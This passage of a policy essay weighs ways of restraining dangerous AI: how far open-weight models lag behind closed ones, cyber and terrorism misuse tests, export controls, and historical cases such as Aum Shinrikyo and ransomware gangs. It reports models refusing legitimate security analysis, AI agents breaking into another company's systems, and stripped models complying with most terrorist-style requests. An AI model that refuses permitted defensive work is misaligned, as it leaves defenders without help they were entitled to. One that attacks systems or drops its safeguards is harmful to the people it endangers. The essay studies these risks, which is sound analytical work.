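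Hosting companies are the best point of control after release, because many people who want to use a large model would rather rent access to it than buy the machines. There are many such companies, and seven were already offering Kimi K3, a model more than three times the size of GLM-5.3, through one marketplace on the day the Chinese company Moonshot AI published its weights (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). A government could require the hosts on its territory to check their customers, but Hadley points out that someone could offer a stripped model as a service to the rest of the world from a country with lax rules.

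### A lead of months

A rule that binds only the leading developers delays dangerous AI by roughly as long as their lead over the best open models. Estimates of that lead depend on which skill researchers measure.

| Source | Skill | Period or date | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
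| AISI | Cyber attack | Open models from January–September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Cyber attack | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber attack | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The general figures come from an index that combines many tests. In May Epoch AI put the gap at 8 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The estimates in the table show no steady trend, but all are under a year.

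AISI gave each model 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and a few longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 from June 2026 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The simulated networks had no defenders who could respond, so the results are better evidence of how the models compare than of what they would achieve against a well-protected company.

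The lag between open and closed models could widen after a sudden jump at the frontier. AISI saw such a jump in April 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its figures do not predict when open models will catch up. GLM-5.3, released four months later, only matched the level that the leading closed models had reached early in the year, by Epoch AI's measure. In a joint British and American test in July, Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 software flaws, while the best American models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20.

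Suppose a government lets only vetted organisations use a closed model because it is good at breaking into computers, and anyone can download a comparable open-weight model six months later. The delay is valuable because defenders with access can find and repair weaknesses in that time, but it is too short for ordinary lawmaking. The EU needed a year between the start of its duties for general-purpose models and its power to enforce them.

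Leaders can also cite a short lag to argue against any rule that applies only to them. Anthropic made a version of this argument in June, when it pointed out that a Chinese competitor's model could find the same flaws as Fable 5. The argument is weaker if followers rely on distillation, because restricting access to the leading models may then slow the followers too.

Defenders may have even less than six months. Software companies often publish the code for a fix before most users have installed it. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes to the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

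### How models respond to would-be terrorists

Tech Against Terrorism funded its own test of how AI models respond to requests a terrorist might make. Its team listed 152 ways of misusing AI for terrorism and tried 26 of them on 27 models, 23 of which were open. Each written question stated a wish to do harm, gave a harmless purpose such as research, or gave no particular purpose. The team asked no follow-up questions and did not try to trick the models. It also searched the web for the same subjects and graded whether a model's answer went beyond what a competent person would have found in a similar time.

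- About a third of the answers gave meaningful help beyond a web search.
- The models refused completely in 57 per cent of cases. In another 15 per cent they warned about the request and then answered it anyway.
- When the purpose changed from causing harm to research, the share of requests that the models met rose from 17 to 42 per cent.
- Two open models whose safeguards other people had removed met 89 and 100 per cent of the requests.

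The Media Line's *Saudi Arabia Warns AI Is Becoming a Counterterrorism Threat* reports 2,339 graded answers, or about 87 per model. If each model received the same number of questions, the two stripped models produced only about 7 per cent of the answers, so they cannot explain the overall result. With 87 answers per model, each refusal rate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so any ranking of individual models is rough.

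Hadley treats the results as a lower bound, because a real user could persist after a refusal, and the team tested only English. But the results may also overstate the danger. The graders judged whether a text would help, but a person with a helpful text still needs materials, skill and time, and may be caught. The published report also leaves out technical details for safety reasons, so outsiders cannot fully check the grades.

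The test does not show that unaltered open models are less safe than closed ones. The models that ranked safest were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi. The test included only four closed models, too few for a firm comparison. But a closed developer can use these results to repair its safeguards for every user at once, while the publisher of an open model can only release a better version and hope that people switch.

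### Arguments over publication

Few people in this debate want to ban open models. Hadley calls them one of the field's most valuable developments, but wants developers to test before publishing whether others could remove the safeguards. If the safeguards are easy to remove and the model is highly capable, he thinks it may be right to control the release or withhold the model.

The main argument for such a threshold is that a developer cannot take back a model once it is published. Wrongly withholding a model delays its benefits by some months, while wrongly publishing one may cause deaths for years.

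Setting the threshold is difficult, however, because a test before release measures the model as it is that day, and others can train it further. Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score with more training. Most who download a model lack Z.ai's resources, but the example shows how much a published model can still improve.

According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek's new policy compares each model it considers releasing with the strongest open model and the leading closed models. Comparing it with existing open models is sensible, because withholding a model achieves little if it is no more dangerous than what is already public. But if each new release were 10 per cent more dangerous than the most dangerous open model before it, eight releases would more than double the danger, even though no single release would look reckless.

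Supporters of open models worry about who controls access to closed ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count of 49 cloud regions with AI chips in the United States and China together, and 52 in all other countries combined. Most countries cannot train a leading model, so they must rent one from a foreign company or download one. The Fable 5 shutdown shows the risk of renting, since no government could have switched off copies on customers' own machines. This is a strong argument for having some good open models, but a weaker one for publishing every model, however dangerous. Downloading a model also does not give a country the means to train its successor.

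Companies on both sides of the debate also have a commercial interest in it, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong. In July, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies published an open letter against "premature restrictions", which they said would push users towards Chinese models (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models. OpenAI sells access to closed models, and its president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open models with strong cyber skills would speed up attacks.

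Gomes argues that governments can make people less safe by restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative, because users will move to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unapproved tools, where nobody can watch them. His evidence includes a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using banned AI tools. The survey shows people evade bans on convenient tools, but an employee who breaks an office rule to draft an email is not very similar to someone planning an attack. Gomes also notes that researchers have undone the safeguards of closed models through the developers' own customisation services, but there the developer can notice the misuse and close the service.

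Hugging Face supplies the best example for his side. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, Hugging Face said it used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help. A request to analyse an attack can look much like a request to carry one out. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of SaferAI, replies in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that this overstates the benefit, because a hospital cannot change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

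The Hugging Face case shows that blanket refusals harm defenders, but it doesn't show that defenders need the weights to be public. A closed developer could have given verified security staff a less restricted version, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Such a scheme would have to approve people within hours, and it would leave out defenders in countries that the developer or its government distrusts.

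### When encryption was a munition

The United States has tried before to keep powerful software from foreigners. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a State Department licence. The government wanted to be able to read foreign communications, so companies could usually export only weak versions with 40-bit keys.

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for strong email encryption. Somebody soon posted it on the internet, and it spread abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether he had broken the export law, then dropped the case in 1996 without charges. The export controls did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published the program's source code on paper in 1995. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed copy of a newer version and rebuilt the software legally.

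Foreign suppliers filled much of the gap that the controls left. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. In the United States, a student, Daniel Bernstein, sued for the right to publish an encryption program, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The full court agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the court could decide. Anyone could then publish encryption source code online after notifying the government.

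The controls had an effect while they lasted. For years American companies sold versions of their web browsers abroad that used weak keys, and in 1995 a French researcher broke one of these keys in about eight days using spare capacity on ordinary research computers. In 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

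The encryption precedent is discouraging for any attempt to control weights after publication, but it is less relevant to control beforehand. A competent programmer could write strong encryption from a published description, so the government would have had to stop thousands of people, whereas only a few companies can train a leading model, and they need equipment that governments can track. Encryption also mainly protects its users, while critics of open weights fear models that help people attack others. American courts have not settled whether weights are speech. Weights are billions of numbers that no human can read as an argument, but treating source code as speech once seemed odd too.

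### American, European and Chinese rules today

American export rules generally do not cover software that its owner has already made public. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but left out open ones, and the government abandoned it that May. The Commerce Department might still stop an American developer from publishing a model's weights by sending a letter like the one it sent to Anthropic. Khawam (2026) likewise argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that such controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

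Washington has done little about foreign open models. The Next Web reports that the government's voluntary review of new models does not appear to cover open ones so far. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, describes a plan to make American companies disclose when they use Chinese models. Disclosure might embarrass a firm such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen, but it would not deter criminals.

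The EU's AI Act exempts providers that publish a model under a free and open licence from writing technical documentation for regulators or for businesses that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models that carry systemic risk. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence that restricts certain commercial users may not qualify for the exemption. Kimi K3's licence probably doesn't qualify, because it requires large hosting businesses to make a separate agreement with Moonshot.

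The EU's compute threshold for systemic risk also misses some strong open models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, a little over half the threshold. The model scored within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's general index, though GPT-5 took more than ten times as many operations to train, by a much rougher estimate. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it has to identify the model first.

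Most people who alter an open model do not take on a provider's duties. Under the guidelines, they count as providers only if their changes use more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model at the EU's threshold, that is about 3 × 10^24 operations. The 26-minute training run for s1, a small reasoning model from 2025, used roughly 10^19 operations, about 300,000 times less. Removing safeguards can take a similarly small amount of computing power.

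China has recently moved furthest towards control before release, although its leaders also promote openness. In July, Xi Jinping called for both more open-source AI and "security and controllability" in the same speech. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warned against focusing only on the call for openness.

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's export control list. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that the criteria for large models include 10^26 training operations, two trillion parameters or a place in the world's top ten. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would meet the parameter threshold. GLM-5.3 is too small to meet it but might have qualified through its ranking. The draft targets the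 transfer of the technology itself and leaves foreigners free to use Chinese models through websites and apps.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that one part of the rules took effect at once, requiring exporters to register any transfer of the listed technologies, including a licence to foreign users, before it happens. Within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to publish models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Registration gives the government advance notice of what a company is about to release, though it is not yet approval.

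Companies reacted before the rules were final. Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' ability to carry out cyber attacks, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. In December DeepSeek announced that it would require separate internal approval to publish the weights of a model cleared for its online service.

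These steps answer part of the objection that states cannot restrain open-weight developers. Most of the leading ones are in China, and weights that anyone in China can download are available everywhere else, so banning their export in practice means banning their publication. The draft also aims to protect China's technological lead, so the government might block a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. Other countries have no say in the decision, and a developer outside China could publish a comparable model without Beijing's approval.

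## Small groups and individuals: Aum Shinrikyo and ransomware gangs

Once anyone can download a capable model, restraint depends largely on police finding the people who misuse it. Japan had a well-organised state, but in the early 1990s it failed to look closely at Aum Shinrikyo while the sect was making nerve agent. Russian authorities could find many of the ransomware criminals who extort foreign companies, but they rarely prosecute them.

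### A rich sect with its own scientists

Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. It had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Asahara predicted an apocalypse, and after his candidates won almost no votes in the 1990 parliamentary election, he decided to hasten it.

*Japan's Aum Shinrikyo, the Changing Nature of Terrorism* (Hughes, 1998) puts the sect's assets at about $200 million, while the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) puts them at more than $1 billion. Even the lower sum is far more than most violent groups have. Aum recruited scientists, set up companies to buy chemicals and bought a military helicopter in the former Soviet Union.

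Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons failed. In 1990 members sprayed what they believed was a deadly toxin near Japan's parliament, the Imperial Palace, an airport and two American naval bases. In 1993 they released a liquid containing anthrax bacteria from the roof of their building in Tokyo. No one is known to have fallen ill, not even members who accidentally exposed themselves.

Bleek thinks Aum most likely never obtained a dangerous strain of either organism, and that it would probably have failed at a later stage if it had. The head of the programme had studied virology but lacked practical experience with bacteria. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) concludes that mass-casualty bioterrorism may be far harder than people often claim. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of the sect, says that working with bacteria takes a practical feel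 that written instructions do not give, while trained people can make chemical weapons by following a recipe (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

Aum succeeded in making sarin, a nerve agent. On 27 June 1994, members released it in Matsumoto near the lodgings of three judges who were about to rule on a land dispute involving the sect. Seven people died. On 20 March 1995, members released it on five Tokyo subway trains to disrupt an expected police raid, killing 12 people. Many accounts put the number of injured at 5,500, but Olson's *Aum Shinrikyo* (1999) puts it at just under 3,800. Experts told the Senate staff that better sarin and a better way of spreading it could have killed tens of thousands.

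### Six years of warnings

The Senate staff listed Aum's known crimes and the complaints against it. Other sources add some warnings. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004) describes the late testing of a sample from the 1993 release. Hirata (2001), a member of a lawyers' group opposed to Aum, recalls the group's report to the police.

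| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Families complain of kidnapping and assault; a lawyer for the sect's opponents disappears with his wife and baby son | Police solve the murders only after the subway attack, when members confess |
| Summer 1993 | Neighbours complain of foul fumes from Aum's Tokyo building | Police take samples; scientists test one for anthrax in 1999–2001 |
| September 1993 | Two members admit carrying dangerous chemicals on an aircraft in Perth, Australia | A court deals with that offence |
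| July 1994 | A strong smell spreads from Aum's rural compound, soon after the Matsumoto attack | Aum refuses to let police in, and they do not pursue the matter |
| September 1994 | The lawyers' group reports Aum to police in Kanagawa | No large raid follows for six months |
| January 1995 | A newspaper reports traces of sarin near the compound; Olson warns of an attack on the Tokyo subway | Police plan a raid, but Aum attacks first |

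The Japanese state could do a great deal once it decided to act. The Los Angeles Times article *Police at First Overlooked Obvious Clues* (2001) reports that 2,500 officers raided Aum's buildings within days of the subway attack. They arrested members for anything they could, including riding stolen bicycles and failing to return a library book, and held more than 300 people by early May. Some of the evidence that led them to Aum, such as suspicious chemical purchases and photographs of the helicopter, had been available all along.

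Several things had held the Japanese authorities back. Aum was a legally recognised religious body, which made officials cautious. Hughes emphasises habits left over from the Cold War. The Public Security Investigation Agency, created in 1952 to monitor subversive groups, devoted one of its two investigative bureaux to communists and radicals and regarded religious groups as outside its responsibility. In 1996 the police admitted that their system for gathering information on such groups had been insufficient. The agencies also protected their own jurisdictions and did not share what they knew.

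Japan failed to stop Aum mainly because of poor detection, and gaps in the law mattered less. Japan had no specific ban on making sarin until April 1995, a month after the subway attack, but murder and kidnapping were already crimes. It had also banned private production of biological weapons in 1982, yet the authorities prosecuted no one for Aum's failed biological attacks, as Sugishima (2012) points out in *Aum Shinrikyo and the Japanese Law on Bioterrorism*. A world government that was equally poor at detection would have missed Aum too.

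One episode suggests that modest policing might have been enough to restrain Aum. In 1990, police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Fearing a raid, the sect dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, which the police did not know about. It resumed its biological work in 1992. Bleek argues from the sect's history that responding firmly to early crimes makes later, worse ones less likely.

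Japan did not have to monitor everybody to prevent another Aum, either. In 1997 a commission refused to dissolve the sect under an anti-subversion law because it saw too little evidence that the group could attack again. The government later gained the right to inspect the sect's premises at any time, and the sect had to report its members and finances every three months. This kind of monitoring works for a group the police already know is dangerous, but it would not help against a few people who have no public following and whose families and neighbours have no reason to complain.

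### REvil and the Russian arrests

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many gangs work as franchises, in which developers supply the software and the payment system, and affiliates break into companies and share the proceeds with them. REvil, a Russian-speaking gang, was one of the largest. At the end of May 2021 it attacked the meat producer JBS, which paid $11 million. In July it used a flaw in software from the American company Kaseya to reach as many as 1,500 businesses, and demanded $70 million. Hundreds of supermarkets in Sweden had to close because their tills stopped working.

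Between those two attacks, President Joe Biden met President Vladimir Putin in Geneva and gave him a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that should be off limits. After the Kaseya attack, Biden told Putin by telephone that he expected Russia to act against criminals on its territory even when the state had not sponsored them. REvil's websites went offline a few days later, for reasons nobody has established. They returned in September and disappeared again in October, reportedly after the United States and other countries hacked the gang's servers.

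On 14 January 2022 Russia's security service, the FSB, announced that it had raided 25 addresses linked to 14 suspected members, acting on information from the United States. It seized cash and 20 expensive cars. An American official said that one of the suspects was responsible for the attack on Colonial Pipeline, which had disrupted fuel supplies on the US east coast the previous May.

Six weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and the two governments' talks on cybercrime ended. Russian prosecutors still prosecuted eight men, but on narrower charges, mainly over stolen payment-card data. Four received sentences of four and a half to six years in October 2024. The other four received five years in June 2025, and the court released them for time already served. Russia did not convict any of them for the JBS or Kaseya attacks. An American court sentenced Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian affiliate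 who took part in the Kaseya attack, to 13 years and seven months for more than 2,500 REvil attacks, according to The Hacker News' *Ransom Cartel Creator Gets 16 Years in Prison for Operating Ransomware-as-a-Service* (2026).

Russia already had laws against hacking, and the January raids showed that its police could find the suspects when the government wanted them to. But the government had no lasting reason to punish people whose victims were foreigners, and the gangs try not to give it one by choosing victims elsewhere. In 2021, Ransom Cartel, a gang run by a Belarusian, advertised for access to corporate networks anywhere outside the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics that includes Russia. Help Net Security's *Conti ransomware gang member sentenced to 102 months in prison* (2026) describes a gang with closer ties to the state. According to American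 prosecutors, it had an office in St Petersburg and included many former Russian police officers, who used their contacts to search government databases.

### What the cybercrime conventions require

The Convention on Cybercrime, often called the Budapest Convention, has about 80 parties, including Australia and the United States. Parties must make hacking a crime, give their police powers to preserve and seize electronic evidence, and keep a contact point open day and night for urgent foreign requests. A state that refuses to extradite a suspect only because he is its citizen must pass the case to its own prosecutors when the other state asks. Russia never joined. It objected especially to a clause that lets police obtain data stored in another country with the consent of someone entitled to disclose it.

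Russia instead promoted a United Nations treaty, the Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. It opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, and Russia signed it there, but the United States did not. The treaty takes effect 90 days after the fortieth state ratifies it. It contains similar duties on hacking, evidence and extradition, and also requires states to help each other collect electronic evidence of other crimes punishable by at least four years in prison. Human rights groups fear that repressive governments will use this requirement to pursue critics abroad.

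Neither treaty can do much about a government that does not want to cooperate. A state may refuse assistance that it thinks would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. If it refuses to extradite a suspect because of nationality, it must consider prosecuting the case itself, but it need not win a conviction. Russia could have handled the REvil suspects much as it did and claimed to have met this duty. The UN treaty lets one state take another to arbitration and then to the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out of that clause when it joins. Neither treaty has an equivalent of FATF's grey list.

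The conventions are more useful among governments that already want to help each other. Recent American cases depended on suspects who lived in or travelled to such countries. ITPro's *Russian sentenced to jail for his part in ransomware attacks* and Greig's *Nefilim, Hive ransomware operator given five-year-plus sentence after guilty plea* (2026) cover two of these cases.

| Person | Role | Country that handed him over | Sentence |
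|---|---|---|---|
| Yaroslav Vasinskyi | REvil affiliate | Poland | 13 years 7 months |
| Maksim Silnikau | Founder of Ransom Cartel | Poland | 16 years |
| Deniss Zolotarjovs | Put pressure on victims for a Conti-linked gang | Georgia | 8 years 6 months |
| Aleksei Volkov | Sold access to company networks | Italy | 6 years 9 months |
| Artem Stryzhak | Nefilim and Hive affiliate | Spain | 5 years 10 months |

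All four countries belong to the Budapest Convention, though Italy, Poland and Spain also have extradition treaties with the United States. The people on the list had left their safe havens or never had one, which shows how much protection a safe haven gives. Volodymyr Tymoshchuk, whom prosecutors call an administrator of Nefilim, is still free, and so are two men charged with Silnikau in a separate case. A gang leader who stays in Russia has little to fear from an American indictment, though he cannot safely travel abroad.

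### Payments and police takedowns

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that victims paid ransomware gangs about $820 million in 2025, 8 per cent less than in 2024, according to The Defiant's *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025*. The number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by about 50 per cent, which implies that the average payment per claimed attack fell by almost 40 per cent. Victims paid 28 per cent of ransoms, a record low, according to TodayOnChain's *Ransomware Revenue Declines for Second Year Despite 50% Surge in Attacks*. But the median payment rose by 368 per cent, according to Bashir (2026).

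The small fall in ransom payments from 2024 to 2025 may not be real. Chainalysis first put the 2024 total at about $814 million, then raised it to $892 million as it identified more of the gangs' accounts. A similar revision would lift the 2025 total to about $899 million. The number of attacks comes from the gangs' own claims, which they can exaggerate. The fall since 2023 is clearer, since Chainalysis put that year's payments at $1.25 billion.

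Police operations probably contributed to that decline. From July 2022 the FBI spent about seven months inside the Hive gang's systems, gave more than 300 victims the keys to unlock their files and then shut down the gang's servers. Agents estimated that they had saved victims $130 million. In February 2024 a British-led operation took over the website of LockBit, then the most active gang. Payments to LockBit fell by about 79 per cent in the second half of that year, by Chainalysis' count. Crowdfund Insider's *On-Chain Ransomware Payments Dip Slightly but Remain Relatively Stable* reports Chainalysis' view that sanctions and action against the gangs' hosting services have raised the gangs' costs. Better backups and insurers' reluctance to cover payments may also explain part of the decline.

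Takedowns disrupt gangs without removing the people behind them. Ransom payments peaked in 2023, the year the FBI closed Hive. Stryzhak had moved to Hive from Nefilim, and other affiliates can switch gangs just as easily. After the FBI disrupted the BlackCat gang in December 2023, the gang lifted its ban on attacking hospitals. Two months later an affiliate attacked Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical claims. Its parent company paid a $22 million ransom.

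Partial success like this is worth having against ransomware but would not be enough against a weapon that could kill millions in a single use.

### Novices in a laboratory

The best public evidence on whether AI helps unskilled people with dangerous biology comes from a trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks in mid-2025, participants worked alone and without training on five tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Graders did not know who had used AI.

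The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed. At the success rates they actually saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked and learned to grow cells about six days sooner. After seeing the results, the researchers decided to pool the tasks, and they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6 times, so AI may have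 made no difference or a large one.

The trial left out some obstacles that a real group would face, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. But the models tested are more than a year old, and newer ones may be better at the steps where these made mistakes. No published trial of this kind has tested 2026 models.

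The result also applies poorly to a group like Aum, because the participants were beginners. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts get more from AI because they can tell which answers are wrong. Aum's scientists fell between the two, with relevant degrees but little practical skill in the field that mattered. A good AI adviser might have told them much earlier that their material was harmless, but it would not have given them the skill they lacked, and Asahara might have ignored its advice.

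### What AI changes for criminals

In cyber attacks an AI model can do much of the work itself, so a lack of manual skill matters less. The tests by Britain's AI Security Institute and Epoch AI show how capable open models have become at such attacks, but they don't show how many criminals use them.

Gangs could already buy what those tests measure. Volkov sold access to company networks for up to $1,000 plus a share of the ransom. Ransom Cartel's advertisement offered $100 and up for access to firms with revenue of at least $10 million. If AI makes break-ins cheaper, sellers like Volkov will be the first to face competition, and the gangs' profits will still depend on making victims pay.

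AI could help there too. Zolotarjovs' job was to read stolen files, research the victims and find what would hurt them most, which in one case meant children's health records. That work is slow for a person, but a language model can read thousands of documents in an hour. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its coding agent against at least 17 organisations to break in and to decide which data to steal and how much to demand, work that would once have needed a team.

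Such reports come from AI companies and cover only the customers they have caught. Nobody can similarly observe criminals who run open models on their own machines. The rise in claimed attacks in 2025 is not good evidence of AI's influence either, because takedowns of large gangs may have produced more small ones.

AI helps a ransomware gang less with collecting its money than with breaking in. The gang still has to move the ransom through cryptocurrency services that governments can sanction or shut down. A group that wants to kill people has no ransom to collect, so these measures would not affect it, and the prospect of arrest while travelling abroad would not deter it. Police would have to notice it while it was preparing. They had many chances to notice Aum because it was large, rich and violent for years. A smaller group with a capable AI model might need fewer people and make fewer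 mistakes that neighbours could see or smell. If it used a company's model, the company would have a record of its questions. If it ran an open model, the first outsiders able to notice it might be the firms supplying its materials, some of whom already screen orders for synthetic DNA.

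## Companies governing themselves across borders

In 2009 five companies that make synthetic DNA agreed to check their customers' orders for dangerous sequences, although hardly any government required it. Their agreement is transnational private governance, because each company applies the rule wherever it trades. AI developers have made many similar promises since 2023, but most are too recent to judge by results. Private rules for synthetic DNA, chemicals and nuclear power have a longer record.

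### DNA suppliers and their competitors

The five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which now has members in North America, Europe and Asia. Members compare each order with a shared database of regulated pathogens and toxins. They also check that the customer is a real organisation with a plausible use for the material, and they can refuse an order or report it to the authorities. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80 per cent of the world's commercial capacity for making genes.

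The other 20 per cent belongs to companies that have promised nothing. Some screen orders anyway, but screening takes staff and time, so a supplier that skips it can be cheaper and faster. The market share also overstates the protection, because a buyer whom one member turns away can try a non-member.

Membership in the consortium does not guarantee good screening either. In a test made public in 2024, researchers at MIT sent disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 suppliers, and 36 filled them, including consortium members. The buyer was a genuine research organisation, so the suppliers can fairly defend their customer checks, but not their sequence checks.

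Private screening can adapt quickly. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. Before publishing, they told the software's makers in confidence, and the makers' updated programs caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, and in 1988 its American counterpart made the programme a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution, accidents and transport. The American association relied largely on members' own progress reports and had no explicit penalties for those that fell behind.

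King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the promise made a difference. From 1987 to 1996, they followed 3,606 American plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Federal law already required these plants to report their toxic emissions, so King and Lenox had figures for both members and non-members. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business, and looked at how fast members and non-members improved.

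Companies that joined tended to pollute more than similar companies that stayed out. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and some estimates suggest they improved more slowly. Plants that pollute more usually have more cheap improvements left to make, so an effective programme should have been able to cut these members' pollution easily.

Companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, so hidden differences between members and non-members might explain differences in their pollution. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to correct for this, using data up to 2001, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants studied was falling by about 4 per cent a year. Responsible Care has since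 spread to more than 60 countries, and the American industry association later began to require outside certification.

### The nuclear operators and their regulator

American electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. One company's accident had put every reactor owner's business at risk, a point the political scientist Joseph Rees made in the title of his history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

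Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other companies spends roughly two weeks at each plant and grades it from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's. The industry's mutual insurer requires its customers to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

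The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the 2000s. INPO was only partly responsible for the drop, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

INPO's dependence on that regulator, which Rees calls the "gorilla in the closet", became clear at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. INPO had criticised its management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a harsh assessment of the managers, and the company's two top executives left early in 1988.

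### When private rules bind

These three cases suggest five conditions under which companies keep rules that they made themselves.

- *Few firms.* A few dozen electricity companies could all join INPO and watch one another. Most American chemical companies never joined Responsible Care.
- *A shared reputation.* Members have reason to police one another if the public will blame all of them for one company's failure.
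- *Outside audit.* INPO's inspectors visited the plants, while Responsible Care relied on members' own reports.
- *Exclusion that hurts.* A nuclear operator that left INPO would lose its insurance. A DNA supplier that leaves the consortium loses little.
- *A credible threat of state action.* Companies take a private inspector more seriously if a public one may follow.

INPO met all five conditions, so its success does not show which of them mattered most. The threat of state action may make the others easier to meet, because companies have a reason to accept inspectors if they expect a harsh law otherwise.

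Governments also tend to take an interest once private rules matter. Daugirdas quotes the political scientist Walter Mattli as saying that private governance "rarely seems to stay purely private". In Mattli's example, accounting associations from ten countries founded the International Accounting Standards Board. By 2010 more than a hundred countries had adopted its standards, and critics objected to a private body having so much influence. The board became partly public, with a monitoring body under state control.

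### The Seoul commitments and Anthropic's pause

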